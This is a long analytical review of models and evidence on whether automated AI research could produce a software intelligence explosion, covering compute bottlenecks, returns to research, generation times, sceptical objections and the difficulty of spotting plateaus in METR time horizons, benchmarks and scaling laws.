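Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this shift. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute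 per employee.

In their model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and growth runs away when λ exceeds β, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, in proportion to labour's weight in research. With a weight of one half, a λ of 0.6 counts as 0.3, and the earlier example with β = 0.5 fades instead of running away.
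- If σ is below 1, compute limits research however many AI researchers there are. Growth runs away only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

The first specification treats all research compute alike and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The second measures compute by how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its best model, since those experiments need more compute as the best models grow. It gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the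 first supports an explosion and the second practically rules it out.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data but is also uncertain, because σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

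Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Laboratories can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second specification addresses the first of these points. Better software lets a laboratory run larger experiments on the same chips, but it also makes the best model effectively larger, so the number of experiments the laboratory can run at the best model's scale stays the same. Small tests help, but a fixed ability to extrapolate from them gives a one-time gain that doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning from ever smaller tests relative to the best model,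 and nobody has shown whether they can.

### More workers or better workers

The standard model measures the quantity of AI labour but not its quality. As Ord notes, it describes an explosion in the supply of labour, not in intelligence. Tadepalli objects that, under this model, enough labour can make up for any lack of quality, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

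He separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks complement each other, so speeding up one doesn't remove the need for another. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips, and the same total AI labour, across more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, and the lower of the two sets the long-run pace.

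Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast AI efficiency is growing into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, and compared it with laboratory staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At that central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

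Nobody can observe capability in his sense directly, because no one has a complete list of research tasks. He estimates it from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his baseline figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He credits 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute.

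The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The simulation that produced the interval has a lower median, 2.01, because the baseline values of two important inputs lie towards the favourable end of their ranges. The estimate also assumes that long research tasks resemble longer versions of METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. But choosing a research direction may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

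Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. That share depends on the distributions he chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it isn't the probability of an explosion. His finding about the bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so an explosion is more likely to fail because AI doesn't get cheap enough to run than because it can't do enough kinds of research.

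The growth rate of efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of that rate vary widely. Prices of openly available models imply that the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli includes, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that pay off more at larger scale. The remaining gains amounted to only about 9% a year.

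If the second figure applied to a world with fixed chips, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and growth would fade quickly. The figure supports Forethought's worry that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, which they could no longer do if the scale stopped rising.

Tadepalli's model leaves out several things that could change its result in either direction. It omits the compute needed for experiments, which biases it towards an explosion if Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, which may understate the effect. It always leaves a small share of tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research. Its data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured largely from late 2022 onwards and the figure from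 model prices covering only April 2024 to November 2025.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, whereas he derives those responses from a model of individual tasks. His method needs more assumptions but can make better use of historical data.

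### How large an explosion would be

An r above 1 means that growth is accelerating now, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. To forecast the size of an explosion, a modeller has to make r fall as software approaches its limit. Forethought notes that r must be 0 at the limit, because no amount of research could improve the software further. Acceleration ends earlier, when r drops below 1.

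Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on a starting value of r and a distance to the ceiling. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The distance comes from the comparison with the brain and the interviews about how much further software could go. It is an assumption of the model, so running the model cannot confirm it.

A simplified version shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold improvement, until it reaches 0 at the ceiling. Acceleration then ends after an improvement of about 150-fold if the ceiling is 13 factors of ten away, about 30-fold if it is 9 away, and nearly 700-fold if it is 17 away. Growth continues after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

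The starting value matters even more. If r starts at 2, growth accelerates for half the distance to the ceiling, which is about a three-million-fold improvement when the ceiling is 13 factors of ten away, but if r starts below 1, growth never accelerates. The steady decline is also only an assumption, and Forethought says it is unclear how quickly r would fall. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was close to its limit, growth would accelerate for almost the whole distance.

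### The time one turn takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. But a laboratory can't use a better model until it has built it, so Ord models improvement in discrete steps. The nth step takes time Tₙ, called the generation time, and raises the system's capability by ΔAₙ.

He proves that growth on this staircase goes vertical if and only if the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total and the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability can pass every level before a given date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then. Even infinitely many aren't enough if the gains shrink so fast that their total stays finite.

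Suppose the first turn takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many turns then fit into two months, so intelligence passes every limit within that time, even if each turn adds the same fixed amount. Now suppose instead that the second turn takes half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. A thousand turns take about seven and a half months and a million take about fourteen, and the total time keeps growing without limit as turns are added. Only a finite number of turns can therefore finish by any given date, so intelligence is always finite, however large the gain from each turn.

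Speeding up the loop therefore matters more than increasing the gain from each turn. Vertical growth is thus harder to achieve than in the standard model, where r above 1 is enough. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, even an r far above 1 produces growth that is faster than exponential but never vertical.

Ord expects such a minimum because the fastest loops bring too little improvement. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a model good at research, and their gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Improving the initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades.

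Forethought suggests that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If every training run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time could approach zero. But by Ord's theorem, growth runs away only if training time approaches zero quickly enough, and he expects it to reach a minimum first.

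It may not matter much in practice whether growth goes vertical or just grows faster than any exponential. In Ord's example, a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never goes vertical. If that measure were software efficiency, it would still grow by all 13 factors of ten in the central estimate of the ceiling within about two years.

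More importantly, both of the theorem's conditions concern the entire future of the process, so the process could still meet them or fail to, whatever any finite record of generation times and gains shows. The same is true of continuous growth if we don't assume that progress is proportional to a fixed power of A. An r of 1.3 today could fall to 0.5 after five more doublings, or a new method could lift an r of 0.8 above 1. Measurements over a finite period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we also assume the form of the curve.

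Tadepalli's conditions avoid this problem only because he assumes his exponents stay constant at every level of technology. Small differences near the threshold also lead to opposite outcomes within the models. Lowering his efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his baseline case, and no current measurement is that precise.

Ord still counts more-than-proportional returns as some evidence for an explosion. He also suggests tracking how the returns change and how far the generation time can fall. Governments could require laboratories to report their generation times. A report that training runs had shrunk from three months to three weeks would show that the loop was speeding up, but not where it would stop.

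### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

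Extrapolating from fast growth can mislead, as it did with world population. The population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

The singularity he argues against is more extreme than what most of the models above describe. Software could improve a hundredfold at an accelerating rate and then slow down, which would count as a software intelligence explosion but might fall far short of a singularity as he defines it. His demand for evidence therefore applies most strongly to forecasts of how large the explosion would be, which rely on interviews and guesswork to estimate how far software is from its ceiling.

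Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only huge increases in labour and capital sustained Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

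The standard model already includes this effect as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that some earlier models include it. The outcome depends on whether β outweighs λ, and his own example suggests that falling productivity doesn't settle that. If progress stayed constant while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Hardware capacity doubled more than twenty times over the same period, so r was about 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it warns they may be too high. Moore's law didn't produce runaway growth, because the extra transistors weren't doing the research and building better chips also took factories and money.

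Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. But in Tadepalli's model, growth can run away even if people still do some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. This requires that AI can eventually do nearly every task. If 5% of research always needed a person, or an experiment that no one could speed up, growth would stay within a fixed bound. Thorstad also points to physical constraints but doesn't estimate how far away they are.

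His most distinctive objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

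Ord doesn't mention Thorstad, but he makes a point that weakens the evidence from games. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in those odds, and nothing in the data makes one scale more natural than the other. Ord also shows that switching between a measure and its logarithm can't create or remove vertical growth, because if one goes to infinity, so does the other.

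This doesn't answer Thorstad completely. He asks defenders of the hypothesis to define intelligence and explain why large increases in it would greatly improve the ability to design better systems. The standard model avoids this difficulty by measuring efficiency, which has a natural unit, the number of AI workers a chip can run. But the difficulty returns when we ask what a millionfold increase in efficiency would let those workers do.

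Thorstad also criticises two well-known arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that when a designer becomes more intelligent, its ability to build intelligent systems always grows in the same proportion. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only modestly above average, helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

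The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI's intelligence would rise quickly if a lot of design effort went into improving it and improvements were easy to make. He gave examples of easy improvements, such as training a system on a much larger library. Thorstad finds several of these examples plausible but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long.

Thorstad's complaint about Chalmers closely resembles Ord's mathematical conclusion that growth at one point on a curve doesn't show what happens later. But this also counts against confident scepticism. Thorstad can show that the evidence for sustained growth is weak, but diminishing returns in other fields don't establish that progress in AI research would fade before AI passed the level people could supervise.

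### What AI researchers expect

People who work on these systems disagree as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in academia. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

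That difference could arise because company researchers see unpublished results that academics don't, or because they work for businesses that gain from high expectations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This figure can't represent the whole field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruiting partly from those who had published on self-improvement and partly through personal recommendations.

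The participants may also have had different growth curves in mind. They heard an intelligence explosion defined as exponential growth that eventually needs no human help. In the standard model, when AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, growth is exponential only in the borderline case, r = 1. Someone who expected steady doubling and someone who expected each doubling to come sooner than the last could both have agreed that an explosion was likely.

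Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Outsiders would then find it harder to estimate r. Tadepalli's main efficiency figure comes from the prices of openly available models, which may improve at a different rate from the private ones doing the research.

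## Can a plateau be seen in the data before it arrives?

Every forecast so far of the size of an intelligence explosion has relied on a ceiling that the modeller chose. Estimating the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to past measurements of capability would be better, but S-curves with very different ceilings look almost the same until the lower one is close to its inflection point.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

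The table shows the earlier S-curve, which starts at 1, doubles every period at first and has a ceiling of 100, alongside one whose ceiling is 10,000. Its last column gives the range of steady exponentials that real measurements of AI progress couldn't rule out over the same time.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Range of steady exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.0–13 |
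| 5 | 24 | 32 | 20–75 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 66–420 |

One curve's ceiling is a hundred times the other's, but after five periods the curves differ by only about 30% and both are still inside the range. The lower curve doesn't leave the range until around the seventh period, when it is more than halfway to its ceiling.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that METR's time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over five periods of 207 days, horizons would grow about 20-fold if the true doubling time is 240 days and about 75-fold if it is 166 days.

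The same difficulty shows up in the growth rate. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls by the share of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is 5% slower than at the start, and at the inflection point it has halved. METR's interval is roughly plus or minus 19%, so any slowdown would fall within it until capability reached about a fifth of the ceiling. Capability would then reach the inflection point in only two of the original doubling times, which is 14 months if horizons double every seven months and eight months at the four-month doubling time Anthropic reports.

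Even this is generous, because the 19% applies to six years of data and a slowdown would at first affect only the latest few models. Estimates over short periods are much noisier. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about six months with models from 2023 onwards, and about three months with models from 2024 alone. A real inflection point would halve the growth rate, a change no larger than the difference between those two estimates.

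Better measurement would help, but some errors are hard to remove. METR collected more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours, to find out how long its tasks take. It then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating success to task length. If the tasks are all harder for models than their length suggests, the models' horizons all shift together and the growth rate stays the same. METR therefore trusts the slope of its trend more than any single model's horizon.

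Errors that depend on the length of the task are worse, because they distort the measured trend. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators had guessed the time needed. METR converted the guesses for the easiest group to about 4 minutes, but its own testers needed 33 minutes on average. These underestimates made weak models look weaker than they were, so progress looked faster. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

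Errors in rating the longest tasks could create a false plateau. METR rates a task by how long it took the people who completed it. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the people succeeded, and those who did may have been unusually quick. If so, the ratings for long tasks are too short, and a model that can do them gets a lower time horizon than it should.

### The same problem in epidemics

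Epidemiologists face this problem with daily data and a much better understanding of the mechanism. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues asked whether anyone could forecast the peak of an epidemic while it was still spreading. *PNAS* published a version that October.

They extended a standard model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered, by adding a confined group that people enter at rate q and leave at rate p. Each infected person at first infects R₀ others, and in the long run that number falls to R₀p/(q + p). The epidemic comes under control only if the long-run number is below 1. Otherwise growth slows for a while and then continues exponentially at a lower rate, until the disease runs out of people to infect.

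The curve of infections bends downwards in both cases, so we can't tell from the bend which one is happening. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020 and found a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. Their 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since something with a 26% chance can still happen, and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. But the closure shows a second difficulty, which is that the people in charge can change the process while someone is forecasting it. The end of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

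Castro and colleagues then tested the model on data with no measurement error. They simulated an epidemic from the model's own equations, using settings under which it would not come under control, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The fit still allowed widely different paths, and adding more data didn't always narrow the range. It correctly gave only a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, but it couldn't determine how large the epidemic would become.

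Other outbreaks suggest when that number becomes available. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, the estimate of the final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looked back at the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and concluded that its three turning points could have been detected 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. For the second phase, whose turning point was 24 May, the estimated total was 223 cases with data up to 25 May, 271 with data up to 29 May, and about 249 from early June onward.

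An AI forecaster has less information than an epidemic forecaster. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and that limit is often within a few factors of ten of the number who are eventually infected. The upper bounds for AI are so high that they rule out almost nothing. AI capability also grows in steps, whenever a company releases a model, so detecting a plateau a few data points late would mean a delay of months, compared with days for an epidemic.

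### Two curves through METR's data

METR's series has already prompted a dispute about a plateau. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential because it needs only two parameters and explained at least 96% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. They had only 12 frontier models, so they thought a curve with more parameters would probably fit the noise. They considered a logistic curve, but wrote that without signs of levelling off "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

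Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried it anyway. They took the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The ceiling is γ. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. (They describe METR as having found an inflection far in the future. The version of METR's paper that covers OpenAI's o3 model makes only the weaker claim that nobody can predict one.)

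They don't report γ, the ceiling, but a logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point, here 6 June. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, released seven weeks earlier, at about 110 minutes. If the curve was at 100 to 120 minutes on 6 June, the ceiling is 200 to 240 minutes, or roughly three and a half hours.

METR's later values are far above that. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours that spring. The comparison isn't exact, because in January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks (Time Horizon 1.1), which gave many recent models longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from about 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it to about five and a half hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

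The first curve failed within months, and METR's exponential also did badly. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. At one doubling every 207 days, that implies a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026, or about four hours with the same adjustment for the new tasks. The actual value was 12 hours, about three times the adjusted figure. Their alternative forecast, which used only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, was much closer. It gave an even chance of reaching one month by 2027. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to one month around May 2027.

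The choice of years therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of curve, and METR could not have determined from the data available in early 2025 which years to use. METR saw that o3 was above the long-run trend, but it had only seven frontier models from the faster period and said it had low confidence in that period's trend.

The failed S-curve fitted its own data well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise the error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. Missing a two-hour horizon by 20% is an error of 24 minutes, but a curve that put GPT-2's two-second horizon a thousand times too low would be off by only about two seconds. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would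 be far larger.

Ge and colleagues' own results show how much depends on the method of fitting. One of their other models multiplies two exponentials together in a way that includes METR's single exponential as a special case. It should therefore fit at least as well as METR's, but its typical error was 54 minutes, three times as large. This is because they fitted it to AI models' success rates on individual tasks, then scored it on time horizons. They acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair.

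Their second forecast splits an AI model's ability into a base part, which comes from training on more text with larger networks, and a reasoning part, which comes from training a model to think through problems step by step. It assumes that the two parts multiply and that each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, the base part's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, and the reasoning part's falls on 6 June 2026.

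Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point and then flattens. The growth rate drops as each curve passes its own inflection point. This result explains how a long exponential trend could consist of technologies that each plateau. However, the model always ends in a plateau because it contains a fixed number of technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that continued growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that their data can't show whether one will arrive.

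This model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it too was well below what METR measured in February. The two diverge after July, and measurements from then on should have shown which fit better, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. METR later found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. That is evidence against an early plateau, though it comes from a different measure and mostly from one company.

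Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They didn't claim to have found the ceiling, and they said continued exponential growth remained plausible. Their missed forecast doesn't refute any of this. Two reasonable curves fitted to almost the same data produced opposite long-run forecasts, and both were wrong about the following year.

### Counting papers and predicting peaks

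In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) forecast a peak from a much longer record, modelling the history of AI since 1950 as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm. They predicted that the third wave, deep learning, would grow fastest around 2024 and, without a theoretical breakthrough, fade between 2035 and 2040. A count of AI papers on a website where researchers post new work gave similar dates.

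The first series counts well-known AI systems and the second counts papers, so neither measures capability. A field can produce fewer notable systems each year while the best of them improve faster, for example when training becomes so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. METR's time horizons rose from about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026, after the supposed peak.

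The data also end in 2023, before the estimated inflection point. By the model's fit, the third wave had then reached about 42% of its ceiling. Jin and colleagues calculate the end of a wave by adding a fixed multiple of its width to its midpoint, so if the midpoint is wrong, the date of the fading is wrong too.

They support the S-curves by showing that these fit better than an exponential. But they also tested a formula first used for financial bubbles, in which growth steepens towards a critical date. It fit the total number of systems almost as well, explaining 99.95% of the variation compared with 99.96% for the S-curves. The S-curves did better on some subsets, such as systems from universities, but on the total, a model in which growth slows is almost impossible to tell apart from one in which it keeps steepening.

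The height of the next wave is hard to predict from the earlier ones. In the fit, the first wave levels off at 15 systems, the second adds 63, and the third would add 1,665. Someone who had correctly identified the second plateau in 2000 would have had no basis for predicting a third wave 26 times as high.

Forecasts of the opposite kind have a poor record too. Jin and colleagues list several. In 1965 Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity in 2021. Two others on their list are still open. The writer Vernor Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity in 2045. The failed forecasts are good evidence that the people who made them couldn't predict the timing, but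 only weak evidence about whether the events will happen.

### When the test levels off first

A graph of AI test scores may plateau because of the test rather than the models, most plainly when scores reach the maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. A graph of the best score will be flat from now on, whatever happens to the mathematical ability of AI models.

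METR's formula shows why such scores trace an S-curve even when ability grows exponentially. The chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how sharply success falls with length. Take β = 1 and a test made up of eight-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon scores 11%. As the horizon doubles, the score goes to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The inflection point comes when the horizon equals the length of the tasks. A forecaster who saw only the scores would correctly predict that they would level off near 100%, and would learn nothing about the horizon, which doubled at every step.

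METR designed the time horizon to avoid this by having no maximum score, but measuring it still requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. The longest tasks in METR's current set take about 16 hours, and METR calls estimates beyond that unreliable. In the example above, raising the horizon from 16 hours to 64 raises the score on eight-hour tasks from 67% to 89%. If a tenth of those tasks contained a fault that rejected correct answers, the score would be 80% instead, and the horizon would appear to be 32 hours. The error grows as scores approach the maximum, so a few faulty tasks can make progress appear to slow.

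Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people must spend days or weeks on each one, and programs can seldom check the answers. A cheaper remedy is to link existing tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts tests of different difficulty on one scale by comparing models that were evaluated on several of them. When models score near the maximum on one test, a harder one can still measure their progress. This works only as long as people keep writing harder tests.

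The kind of task matters as well as its length. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the risk of irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on the messier tasks. But from early 2023 to May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau only on messy work. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the results could have missed a plateau on work of that kind.

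### How a change of scale makes or removes a plateau

Even with a perfect test, researchers must choose what to plot. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its progress can be plotted as reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right, or as the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering.

Suppose the system fails on 1 task in 100, a year later on 1 in 1,000, and a year after that on 1 in 10,000. A graph of its reliability would rise from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% and look like a plateau, while an equally accurate graph of the average number of tasks between failures would rise from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 and look like explosive growth. If the system stopped making mistakes altogether, the first graph would reach 100% and the second would go to infinity, even though nothing strange had happened in the world.

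Whether an AI has levelled off depends on how its performance is measured. Reliability can't exceed 100%, but time between failures has no upper limit, so switching from the first measure to the second can remove the ceiling. Switching to a logarithmic scale, like the one used for chess ratings, can't.

The time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system did METR's kinds of task with perfect reliability at any length. The system might still learn more slowly than a person or need far more compute than a better system. Kwa and colleagues note that any AI that could do everything human experts can, however long it took the experts, would automatically have an infinite horizon. So the horizon could rise steeply as AI approached the human level on these tasks, and the rise alone would not be evidence of ability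 far beyond that level.

An inflection point is even less robust than a plateau, because taking a logarithm removes it. A logistic curve plotted in minutes steepens and then flattens, but its logarithm flattens from the start and so has no inflection point. The date of 6 June 2025 therefore applies to horizons measured in minutes. Someone who considered each doubling of the horizon an equal step forward would have plotted the same fitted curve on a logarithmic scale and found no inflection point.

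People using these measurements have to choose the scale that suits their decision. A company whose agents complete a million tasks a day cares that raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts daily failures from 10,000 to 1,000. Someone supervising one agent may care more about how long it can work before anyone needs to check it. A regulator worried about a dangerous skill may need to know only whether the system can do one particular thing.

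### Scaling laws and what they predict

One quantity in AI is unusually predictable. When a company trains a language model, it measures the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next piece of text. A model that gave high probability to what actually came next has a low loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss closely followed

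L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text, counted in word-sized pieces. The second and third terms shrink as the network and the text grow, but E, the irreducible loss, stays the same. The paper estimates it at 1.69 for its training text. Even a perfect model can't reliably predict the name that comes after "She called the dog", so some loss always remains.

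With their values for the other constants, a network of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text has a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute and brings the loss down to about 1.81. The gap between the loss and its floor roughly halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Researchers could estimate this floor well before reaching it. They controlled the size of the network and the amount of text, and could run hundreds of small experiments, which nobody can do with the history of AI.

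A model's ability could keep improving after its loss levels off. The loss is an average over all text, most of which is routine. The key step in a proof contributes very little to that average, so a model could become much better at finding such steps with almost no effect on the loss. The formula also describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages reward it for solving problems, and the floor on prediction loss doesn't apply to those stages.

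Ge and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), which found that shrinking improvements in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising its accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, gives it the same chance of completing 693, ten times as many.

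The same arithmetic was behind an argument in 2022 and 2023 about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, raising the accuracy per digit from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%, so a smooth improvement in accuracy can look like a sudden jump in ability. This explained many of the jumps, but it didn't let anyone predict which abilities the next model would have.

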